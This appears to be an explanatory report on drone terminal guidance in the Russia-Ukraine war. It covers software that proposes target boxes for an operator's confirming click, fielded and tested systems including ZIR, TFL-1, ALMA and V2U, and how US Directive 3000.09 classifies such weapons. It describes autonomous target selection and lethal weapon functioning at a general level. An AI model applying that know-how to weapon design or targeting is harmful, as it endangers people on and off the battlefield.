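# Machine-proposed targets in drone terminal guidance and the question of who selects the target

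## How a drone homes in on a target and where the proposed box comes in

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon during the last part of its flight. Pilots do this by hand for most of the small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, watching live video from the drone's camera, which is why the drones are called first-person-view drones, or FPVs. Since about 2023, developers on both sides have been adding software that takes over the steering for the last stretch. Before it takes over, some of this software also searches the video for vehicles or people and draws a frame around each one it finds. The operator accepts one of the frames with a click, after which the drone may attack. Whether the operator has selected the target or gone along with the machine's selection affects how the law classifies the weapon and who is responsible for the result.

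### One attack, in order

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, a small occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Another pilot had tried twice to hit the site with ordinary FPVs, but Russian jammers had stopped him both times. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself, with his navigator Bober beside him. One of the drone's cameras settled on the eastern side of one building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and the drone began steering itself. It lost its radio link to the two men on the way down, but it kept its sensors on the building, corrected its heading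 and speed, and exploded against an outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers.

All the judgement about what to hit came before the switch. Once the link had gone, neither man could have called the drone back.

The step from confirmation prompt to attack can take only seconds. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video feed of another Ukrainian drone, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes what the screen showed. Early on, a warning of signal loss appears several times. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of the target. By 1:02, the drone has locked on and the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking". The prompt and the attack are about six seconds apart, although the pilot had already been watching the approach for most of a minute. The word "confirmation"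 does not show who found the target, since it would fit equally well whether the pilot had placed the mark himself or accepted one from the software.

### Why jamming created the demand

An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one bringing video back. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* explains why these signals tend to fail near the target, where the pilot needs them most. The drone drops close to the ground to attack, so terrain and clutter get between it and the pilot. Many of the vehicles under attack also carry jammers, and distance makes both problems worse.

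In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, the same official expected AI guidance to raise the rate to around 80 per cent, but this was a forecast from a government with a strong interest in the technology.

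Armies get round the problem mainly by flying the drone on a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but can snap, or by making the drone less dependent on the link. For a while the cable was more successful. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale, and cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. Use appears to have grown since then. The New York Times reported that a single Ukrainian firm had supplied more than 50,000 terminal guidance modules to front-line units by the end of 2025, and the newsletter Trench Art now writes of widespread adoption. Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, spoke to a pilot with the call sign Mex who had struck what looked like a Russian tank at 20 kilometres and said he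 could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

Jamming explains why a drone should be able to lock on to a target, but it explains less well why software should find the target, since a pilot who still has a picture can mark an object by hand. The makers give a different reason for having software propose a box. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* quotes a product manager who says that the software highlights targets the pilot might otherwise miss and eases the pilot's mental load by telling classes of vehicle apart.

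If the link drops before the pilot has locked on, the attack may fail, so pilots have a reason to lock on from further out. The New York Times followed one module whose range for an autonomous attack grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. Through the same lens, a truck at 2,000 metres looks a fifth as wide as it does at 400. This module shows the pilot an enlarged view of the object, which helps, but a pilot who locks on early still has less visual detail to base the decision on.

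### What the detector does

A detector is software that finds objects of certain classes in an image. Its makers set the classes in advance by training it on example pictures. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of classes. For each frame of video, the detector returns a list in which each entry has a location in the picture, a class label and a numerical score for how strongly that patch of the image resembles the class.

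The score measures only resemblance. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that steers by comparing the camera's picture with stored examples, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. A high score for "person" does not distinguish a soldier from a medic or a farmer.

Most of what the detector finds never needs to reach the operator, so the screen shows only detections that score above a detection threshold, each marked with a proposed box. If three trucks are in view and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 gives the operator two boxes. The third truck is still visible but unmarked. At a threshold of 0.2, the third truck also gets a box, and so might a woodpile that scored 0.25. The boxes on offer at one moment are the candidate set, and the operator's acceptance of one of them is called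 the confirming click.

Engineers have worked on target cueing, or pointing out possible targets to an operator, since the early 1970s. Westinghouse's *Automatic Target Cueing Study for Helicopter Fire Control* (1972) proposed a processor that would search a helicopter's infrared picture, sound an alarm and mark the targets on the display, partly because crews suffered from workload and eye fatigue. Honeywell's *Augmented Target Screener / FLIR System* (1976) measured the effect of changing the detection threshold. At one setting, its machine found 94.6 per cent of the man-made objects with a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent, and at another it found 84.5 per cent with a rate of 2.8 per cent.

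After the operator's click, the software locks on to the designated object, following it from frame to frame and steering the drone towards it. A lock can work without a detector. DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* describes a Russian system that, once the operator has picked the target, tracks it by visual contrast, such as the silhouette of a vehicle or the outline of a building. Such software can follow a shape without a label for it, but it can also lose the shape. The Institute for the Study of War mentions footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

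A drone that only holds its last course can look as if it has locked onto its target. When Ukrainian activists published videos of supposedly self-guided hits in March 2024, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* took them to show a drone that kept attacking its chosen target after losing its link. TWZ was more cautious, since both targets were stationary and a drone holding its course might have hit them too. A moving target is a better test, because a drone on a fixed course will miss it.

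### Three designs that reports run together

News reports apply the phrase "AI drone" to designs that divide the work quite differently.

In the operator-marked design, the operator alone finds, chooses and marks the target, and the software only follows it. The New York Times watched a test flight of this kind in western Ukraine. The pilot, Janusz, moved a square cursor over a black S.U.V. on his screen, selected the lock and lifted his hands from the controller, and the drone dived at the car. Just before impact he took back control and steered away. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and could not. At one point the drone turned towards the van Janusz was sitting in, and the option to lock onto it appeared on his screen too.

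In the machine-proposed design, the detector searches the video and draws the boxes, and the operator confirms one. UA.News describes a module that marks vehicles with a rectangle and, once the operator has confirmed the attack, flies the drone to the target even if the link then fails. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian AI Drones Revolutionize Combat* (2025) describes the same division of labour, in which the system finds targets and the operator confirms which are real. The operator in Westinghouse's planned experiments had more to do, since even after a cue he had to move his own cursor onto the target and press a thumb switch.

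In the unconfirmed design, no operator clicks to confirm the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), again drawing on New York Times reporting, says investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that the drone itself then picked its final target there, perhaps the propane tanks. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are a party to the war, and the exact aim point is partly guesswork because the drone hit a wall. The evidence that nobody confirmed the target is stronger. According to the investigators, the drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was sending a radio signal. Even here, the drone chose only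 its target within the petrol station, which people had selected. Ukraine says it is testing its own self-selecting systems in Crimea.

| Step | Operator-marked | Machine-proposed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the area | Human | Human | Human |
| Find an object in the video | Operator | Software, while the operator watches | Software |
| Mark the object | Operator | Software | Software |
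| Release the attack on it | Operator | Operator, with the confirming click | Software |
| Steer to impact | Software | Software | Software |

Finding and marking change hands between the first two columns, and the release of the attack changes hands between the last two.

Real systems do not always fit in one column. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had learned what cars and motorcycles look like, so that if he set his mark while still two or three kilometres from a car, the system would adjust to the car. Here a human marks the target and the software corrects the mark. This does not affect the choice of target when the car stands alone, but if two vehicles are close together, the correction could determine which of them the drone attacks.

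Sources also describe the same drone differently. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a Ukrainian analyst and former drone operator explains that a person finds, selects and marks the target before the software takes over, and the article lists the Hornet attack drone among systems of this type. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet's guidance lets it "independently select its target", even without a connection to the pilot. One account may be wrong, or they may refer to different versions or settings. Accounts of the Bumblebee also differ. At Borysivka two men agreed on a building before they released the drone, yet LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) says it can pick out a particular target from a stored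 set and attack it with or without a pilot. A product label is therefore not much use for determining who selected the target, because that depends on the mode in which someone flew the drone that day.

For two of the designs it is fairly easy to say who selected the object that the drone attacked. Janusz could have put his cursor on anything in view, and in Zaporizhzhia no operator was in radio contact with the drone. It is harder to say for the machine-proposed design, because an attack needed both the software's box and the operator's click. The software found, outlined and labelled the object, which the operator might never have noticed otherwise. But the operator could have clicked on another box or on none. Official texts, including the US directive on weapon autonomy, classify weapons by who selects the target, so the answer has practical consequences.

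## What fielded and tested systems show the operator

The answers to five questions show how a guidance system divides the choice of target between the operator and the software: who finds the object in the video, who labels it, who picks it for attack, whether the operator can pick an object the software hasn't drawn a box around, and what the drone does if the radio link drops. Makers usually describe what happens when the link drops in detail, because units buy their modules to cope with jamming. They tend not to say whether the operator can pick an object without a box, at least for systems that draw boxes.

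### ZIR and the Azov footage

ZIR is a Ukrainian module that fits on any FPV drone, and its developer describes a design in which the machine proposes targets. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones*, based on a late-2024 interview, lists the classes the software recognises: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. That list has eight entries, but the article counts seven types, as does the headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system*. The software may treat two of the entries, such as cars and minivans, as one class, or somebody may have miscounted.

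The developer puts ZIR's recognition range at 150 to 800 metres, depending on the type of target. This range limits how long an operator can look at a box before impact. ZIR's flying speed is not public, but at 120 kilometres an hour, the speed another Ukrainian maker quotes for its own module, a drone covers 800 metres in 24 seconds and 150 metres in 4.5 seconds. For targets that ZIR recognises only at 150 metres, the box might appear less than five seconds before impact.

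The developer says ZIR can "acquire" a target at up to 1,000 metres, which is further than it can recognise one. If acquiring means locking on, the operator may be able to lock on to, and so attack, an object that the software has not yet labelled with a box. But the two ranges may come from different test conditions.

ZIR can follow several targets at once, and one of them is then selected for attack. Militarnyi does not say who selects it. Euromaidan Press, retelling Militarnyi's story, says the operator does, which is plausible because somebody flies the drone with an ordinary remote control. The developer is the only source for all of this. At the time, the company was still improving the system's accuracy, and the defence ministry had not yet codified it, that is, added it to the official catalogue from which the forces buy.

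Better evidence that operators use proposed boxes in combat came a year later, in December 2025, when the German newspaper Bild analysed strike videos from the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard, filmed in the Dobropillia area near Pokrovsk. According to Censor.net's Ukrainian summary of Bild's report, *Сили оборони України дедалі частіше застосовують дрони-камікадзе* (2025), the software marks possible targets in green and priority targets in purple, and a target turns red once the operator has confirmed it. The pilot makes the final choice with a mouse click, and the drone then carries out the strike by itself.

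The purple marks matter most for who selects the target, and the summaries of Bild's report explain them differently. Censor.net says the system marks priority targets automatically, but that a person can still choose which of the proposed objects to highlight as a priority. An English version, benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, calls the purple objects "pre-recognized" and also says that the operator can set priorities. If the software assigns purple, it ranks the candidates before the operator has looked at them, rather than only finding objects and drawing frames around them for the operator to prioritize.

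Both summaries describe the operator choosing among objects the system has already marked, and neither mentions the operator marking anything else. A Ukrainian source who works with such drones confirmed to Bild that the footage was genuine, though he preferred to call the technology "advanced computer vision". The clips therefore show that a unit has used this kind of screen in combat, but not how often operators reject a proposed target, because a unit that publishes its strikes has little reason to publish the attacks it called off.

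In December 2025, Sergey Sumlenny, who directs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that nobody was yet flying fully automatic strike missions because the front was too chaotic and a drone might hit friendly equipment. The longer-range Hornet drone has since made this less clear-cut. UNITED24 Media describes Hornet strikes by the Azov corps on Russian trucks up to 65 kilometres from Ukrainian positions, in which AI helped detect and mark the vehicles over several stages. According to the same outlet, the corps stresses that high-resolution video lets its operators tell military from civilian traffic. They can do so only while the video link holds. In an analysis carried by Modern Ghana, France 24's Observers team examined 13 published Hornet strikes and placed nine more than 80 kilometres behind the front.

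*«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, Radio Svoboda, October 2026) opens with the quotation that comes closest to describing what a proposed box adds. An enthusiastic speaker says that you may not even see the target yourself, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and already puts a little square on it. Any judgement the operator then makes about the object starts from that square.

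### TFL-1 and the drones that carry it

TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has a better-documented combat record than ZIR but probably leaves more of the search to the pilot. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the module takes control for the last 500 metres and strikes a target that the operator has selected, while the company is still developing object recognition. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone* lists the company's five planned stages of autonomy, with terminal guidance first and "target detection and engagement" third. By July 2026 the range had grown, and according to DroneXL (2026) the operator can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. DroneXL states explicitly that a human finds the target and commits the drone to the strike.

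TFL-1's reported modes do not fit this account so neatly. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays reporting by Le Monde, lists three: green for manual tracking, red for "AI targeting" and blue for a neural-network mode against armoured targets. A mode for armoured targets suggests that the module can already recognise some kinds of vehicle. It might draw a box around them, or it might only adjust a mark that the pilot has placed, like the guidance that the pilot Mex described to Reuters. On the evidence so far, TFL-1 is an operator-marked system with some recognition added, but it is unclear what the red and blue modes show on the screen.

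Readers can't determine what the operator sees from the drone's model name alone. DroneXL was writing about a Kolibri, the same model that UA.News had described with a module that draws rectangles around vehicles.

The figures quoted for TFL-1 measure only whether the drone reaches the object. Velhan reports that all of the first ten trial launches hit their designated targets, including some in places that the pilot's radio signal could not reach. Even a module that hits 80 per cent of the time would produce ten hits in a row in about one series out of nine. The early combat results were lower. A pilot of the Nemesis drone brigade, which bought 100 modules, said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

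Half is also no better than the top of the range the Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024 for most FPV units. The brigade may have sent the modules against harder targets, which would make half a good result. But nobody has published a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the module.

The Fourth Law and the arms manufacturer Ukrainian Armor fitted the TFL-1 module to the UB60D, an attack drone with a 60-millimetre mortar round as its warhead. EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* reports their claim that the module makes strikes two to four times more effective. A fourfold improvement in hit rate is possible only if fewer than about a quarter of strikes succeeded before, which would fit new pilots or heavy jamming better than the average unit. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous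 Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also finds a large gain: one or two drones with autonomous navigation can often do what used to take eight or nine. That estimate covers autonomous navigation in general, so it does not isolate the effect of steering the last few hundred metres.

Soldiers' accounts support the view that the guidance helps when the link fails. The commander of Ukraine's 58th Brigade, whose pilots have flown with TFL-1 since March 2025, credits it with overcoming jamming, though his statement appeared in coverage of the company's announcement. An engineer whom Velhan calls Tony says of the field as a whole that reliable performance is "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially when the system must confidently recognize soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

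Neither the trial nor the combat figures measure whether the pilot chose well. If a pilot designates the wrong truck and the drone flies into it, the launch counts as a hit on the designated target.

The UB60D uses TFL-1, so it is more a new airframe than a new way of dividing the work between operator and machine. The headline of Khomenko, *Ukraine’s New UB60D Drone Can Lock Onto Targets Without Pilot Input*, suggests otherwise, but the article reports only that the drone has a module for "automatic target acquisition and tracking" and that it struck a moving ground robot in a demonstration in April 2026. "Acquisition" can mean that software searches the picture and finds a target, but engineers also use it for the moment when a tracker locks onto an object that a person has pointed out. The demonstration would have looked the same in either case, but the second meaning matches what others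 write about TFL-1.

TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, disclosed even less when it announced its Last Mile module in June 2025. Kyiv Post reports that the company promised homing by onboard image recognition from up to 500 metres on stationary targets and up to 150 metres on moving ones. When communication fails, the module flies the drone to the target "Alone. Without you." The company did not say in the announcement who finds, labels or picks the target.

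It does mention that the drone can abort a mission mid-flight. If this means that the pilot can call the drone back, he needs a working link, but the module exists for attacks in which the link fails. If it means that the software decides to abort, the company has not explained on what grounds.

### A Swedish drone that needed no click

In January 2026, a drone over a snow-covered test range in Sweden selected and struck a target without an operator confirming it. The flight was part of Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a programme that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors runs with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous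 NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320.

People had still set the limits of the mission and the priorities by which the drone ranked what it found, and somebody pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but never did. The software chose the individual vehicle, though people had chosen the kind of target. RBC-Ukraine, summarising the same Ars Technica report, says the drone chose according to priorities given in advance, without a direct command from an operator.

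The test also left partly open what happens when the link is lost. The drone did not need communication to finish, but TechRadar notes that the connection stayed up throughout, so the pilot could have intervened at any point. That would not be possible under jamming. BAE's account does not mention the strike.

Scaleout describes the ranking step in more detail in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which covers what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test at Karlskoga. The software scores all the objects it has detected, ranks them and sends the drone after the top one. It updates the ranking during the flight, and if a higher-priority object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. Even if a person had approved the first target, the drone could still pursue a different one.

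Whenever there is a link, the drone also sends its detections to the ground, each with a class, a box and a score. Somebody watching there would have much the same information as the Azov operator gets from his green and purple marks. But Scaleout's drone, unlike the Azov one, does not wait for a click before it attacks. Scaleout says customers can run the search without the attack, and can set the degree of autonomy to suit the mission and the rules of engagement. If this is right, a buyer could turn a machine-proposed system into one that attacks without confirmation, or the reverse, by changing a setting.

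Weapons that pick their own targets existed before ALMA. TechRadar points out that Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the 1990s.

### The disputed case of V2U

Accounts of Russia's V2U attack drone leave open whether it selects targets. Velhan, drawing on Ukrainian experts, describes it as having a reported range of 100 kilometres and "partial autonomous navigation", and says it was probably entering mass production. A drone that steers itself over that distance may still need a person to choose what it hits.

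*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, and the news site AIN, makes a stronger claim about Russian weapons in general. It says Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets by themselves. The study also describes an intermediate kind of system that finds and classifies targets but leaves the decision to an operator. It says a person must confirm the choice "in theory", which suggests that Molfar has little confidence in that step.

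These are claims by one side in a war about the other side's weapons, and a general statement about Russian drones does not show what the V2U does. Physical evidence would be stronger, like the missing antenna investigators could point to in Zaporizhzhia. For the V2U, it would help to know whether the drone carries a video link that works at attack range, and what its operator sees and which controls they can use when the drone detects a possible target.

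### The answers side by side

| System | Finds the object | Labels it | Picks it for attack | Can the operator pick something unboxed? | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIR | Software | Software, eight listed classes | Operator | Not stated | Not stated |
| TFL-1, also on the UB60D | Operator | Not stated; one mode is for armoured targets | Operator | Yes with manual marking; not stated for other modes | Drone continues to the designated target |
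| Last Mile | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Drone flies on to the target |
| Azov footage | Software | Colours show status; object labels not stated | Operator, by mouse click | Not stated | Not stated; drone strikes by itself after the click |
| ALMA | Software | Software | Software, by priorities people set | No pick needed; a pilot could take over | Drone can finish the mission; link stayed up in the test |
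| V2U | Disputed | Not stated | Disputed | Not stated | Not stated |

The ZIR and Azov rows don't show whether the operator can select an object the software hasn't boxed, which affects how much control he has over the choice of target. If he can place his own mark anywhere on the picture, the boxes are suggestions, and he can ignore them and attack something else. If he can only click on boxes, the software limits what he can attack, and he must choose a boxed object or refuse them all.

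### How common proposed boxes are in 2026

There is no reliable count of drones that show their operators boxes around proposed targets. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes broader figures on military AI. In August 2026 it counted more than 200 companies making drones with AI, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті*, and 46 AI products on Brave1 Market, the state's online shop for military technology. Obozrevatel's *Украина расширяет применение ИИ на фронте* adds that Ukrainian forces use over 70 systems with AI or computer vision. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology eventually.

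But these figures combine different kinds of product, including software that recognises targets, software that stabilises the picture and software that steers a drone to an object the pilot has marked. Only the first has to involve a proposed box. The figures also count companies and products, so they don't show how many drones carry each product. Sales figures, such as one firm's 50,000 guidance modules, don't show how many modules draw boxes, and neither does Velhan's count of around 20 brigades using TFL-1.

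Statements about who decides are just as general. The ministry says that a human makes the final choice of target. An association of Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that in most combat systems the algorithm handles detection, while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. If this is accurate, the machine-proposed design is now normal or nearly so. But the association gave no numbers, and its members sell the systems.

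A year earlier, in June 2025, independent analysts at the Institute for the Study of War had found less automation, writing that drones with machine-learning functions still needed general guidance and analysis from an operator. Ukrainian specialists disagree about what AI can do now. According to one passage in UNN's September 2026 article, AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every published long-range strike on Russian supply vehicles. According to another, it still cannot decide which vehicle to pursue and can only head for whatever best matches a stored image. They may disagree partly about the word "select", since a program that heads for the best match has, in one ordinary sense, selected it.

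A machine may also propose the target before the attack drone takes off. The manufacturer TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine that algorithms on reconnaissance drones already highlight shapes that resemble vehicles or camouflaged positions. The ministry says its Avengers software finds 70 per cent of Russian equipment in the video that reaches Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, and takes about 2.2 seconds per target. The ministry has not published how often the software wrongly marks something as Russian equipment.

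People have more time to check a box that software draws around a possible target in reconnaissance video. TAF describes crews who have flown over the same ground for months and compare each new picture with the last, and command-post analysts who go through the footage again. If an FPV pilot then flies to the spot and marks a vehicle by hand, the drone is operator-marked, even though software may have detected the vehicle first.

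## How the US directive on weapon autonomy classifies target cueing

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A drone whose software proposes targets and waits for an operator to confirm one counts as semi-autonomous, as do most of today's precision-guided missiles.

The directive binds only the US defence department, so it does not govern the Ukrainian and Russian drones described so far, but its definitions have spread well beyond the department. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), points to the public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons.

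The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. This probably exempts an FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way to impact. The directive applies once software takes over the steering for the last stretch.

### The definitions

The directive's glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets ...". A weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

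Under the directive, a weapon that needs no further operator input after activation is autonomous, even if the operator can override it. A drone that draws a box around a truck and attacks unless the operator presses "cancel" is therefore autonomous. If it holds off until the operator presses "confirm", it is semi-autonomous, although the operator may be looking at the same box for the same few seconds.

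A specific target group has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who told a drone to attack any military truck on a stretch of road would therefore not have selected a target in the directive's sense. The Swedish ALMA drone would be autonomous under this definition because it chose the vehicle itself, even though people had ranked the kinds of vehicle in advance.

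The Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also allows software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in on selected targets at the end of the flight. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. This comes close to describing the machine-proposed design, in which the detector identifies possible targets, the boxes cue them to the operator, and the lock tracks the chosen object and steers the drone to it.

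Ranking the boxes fits the directive's list less well. The list includes prioritizing "selected targets", which suggests targets the operator has already chosen. If the purple marks in the Azov footage are the software's own ranking, the software is prioritizing candidates before anybody has selected one. This would not by itself make the drone autonomous, because the list is not exhaustive.

Losing the radio link after the click does not change the classification. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This rule allows some risk that the missile will home in on the wrong object. A drone pilot might reduce the same risk by not locking on to a truck while another is driving close beside it.

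### A click-to-confirm drone in the flow chart

Many autonomous weapons need senior review, in which three of the department's top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The directive includes a flow chart for determining which weapons need senior review.

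Suppose the US Army wants a click-to-confirm drone like the one in the Azov footage and intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the chart, that intention alone exempts the drone from senior review, so it goes through the ordinary purchasing process. It still needs a legal review and realistic testing, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Officials also have to document the reason for the exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

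Suppose the army adds a mode in which the drone attacks the highest-scoring vehicle if the link drops before anyone has clicked. This would be useful to units that face heavy jamming. But the drone would lose the exemption, even if units rarely used the new mode, because the exemption covers only weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation.

The chart's remaining exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel (equipment rather than people), and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. An attack drone with an explosive charge is none of these, so the three officials have to review it.

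Before development, reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intend. Before fielding, they need evidence from testing, trained operators, a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review.

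The army could not avoid the review by buying the version that requires a click and modifying it later. The Department of Defense requires senior review when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one outside the exemptions, and it forbids combatant commanders to use or modify weapons in this way without approval. Scaleout's customers may be able to set the degree of autonomy to suit a mission, but a US commander would need approval for a setting that removed the click requirement.

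A drone that could attack without a click, but that nobody plans to use this way, is harder to classify. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do, so this drone seems to fit both definitions. For the purposes of senior review, intended use decides the classification, so identical drones could be classified differently if two armies planned to use them differently. Tan's article in Just Security gives a likely example, the Altius drone from the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target it found.

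Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, does not require a human in the loop, and does not restrict research, prototyping or experiments. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he is well placed to know what its drafters meant, though he is also defending his own office's work. If he is right, US policy does not require anyone to click on a box before a drone attacks. Removing that click from an attack drone does trigger senior review, so more officials have to approve the drone.

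### Whether identifying a target already selects it

The directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for engagement, but its list of permitted functions lets software identify potential targets. When a detector finds a truck and an operator clicks on the box around it, it is not obvious whether the detector or the operator identified the truck for engagement.

The difficulty goes away if identifying a potential target and identifying a target for engagement are separate steps. The detector performs only the first, marking a patch of the image as a possible military truck. The operator performs the second by deciding that the drone should attack that truck. The directive's wording supports this reading. The machine identifies and cues "potential" targets but homes in on "selected" ones, and the text leaves the selection to the operator. The alternative reading would make little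 sense, because the directive would then allow software to identify targets for operators while treating any weapon that did so as autonomous.

The earlier *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a submission to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, makes a similar distinction between software that informs a commander's decision about what to strike and software that selects and engages targets the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. A proposed box informs the operator's decision, and the operator knows about the truck before the drone attacks it.

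The difficulty remains if the detector's work already amounts to identifying a target for engagement. The makers of an attack drone's detector choose its classes because those are the things the drone is meant to attack, and it draws a box around an object so that somebody can approve an attack. By then, the software has picked that object out of everything in view and labelled it as a type worth attacking. If the operator clicks without examining the object, it is hard to name anything he has identified. He has allowed an attack on a target that the software identified, much as he would by not pressing a "cancel" button.

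The two-step reading is the better interpretation of the directive because it gives every word in the list a function and matches how the US government has applied the policy. But it counts the click as a selection whatever the operator was thinking. An operator who accepts every box in half a second has selected a target, just as a careful operator who rejects four boxes and accepts the fifth has. The reading does not settle whether both have selected in a sense that matters morally.

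The word "select" by itself reveals little about who chooses the target, because the US government has used it for both humans and machines. In 2018 the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper for the same UN talks, described missiles that might "select" a target that a human operator had already identified. The government held that this did not delegate the decision to the machine, since the software was carrying out what people intended. With a proposed box the roles are reversed, because the machine identifies the target and the human selects it. The US view was apparently that people remain responsible for the decision whichever verb describes the machine's part.

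### Judgment behind the click

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A click-to-confirm drone therefore has to meet this standard even though it does not need senior review.

The directive does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and the United States explained in its 2018 paper that the word is deliberately flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better, as with the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles faster than a person could.

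In the same paper, dated 28 August 2018, the US delegation argued that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon, but if he only presses a button reflexively to approve the strikes it recommends, he exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation used this example of control without judgment to persuade other governments that "human control" was the wrong thing to regulate, not to criticize confirmation screens. Its example of the opposite was automation that frees an operator from basic tasks and gives him more time to understand the situation. A proposed box could have either effect, depending on whether the operator uses the time it saves to look at the object.

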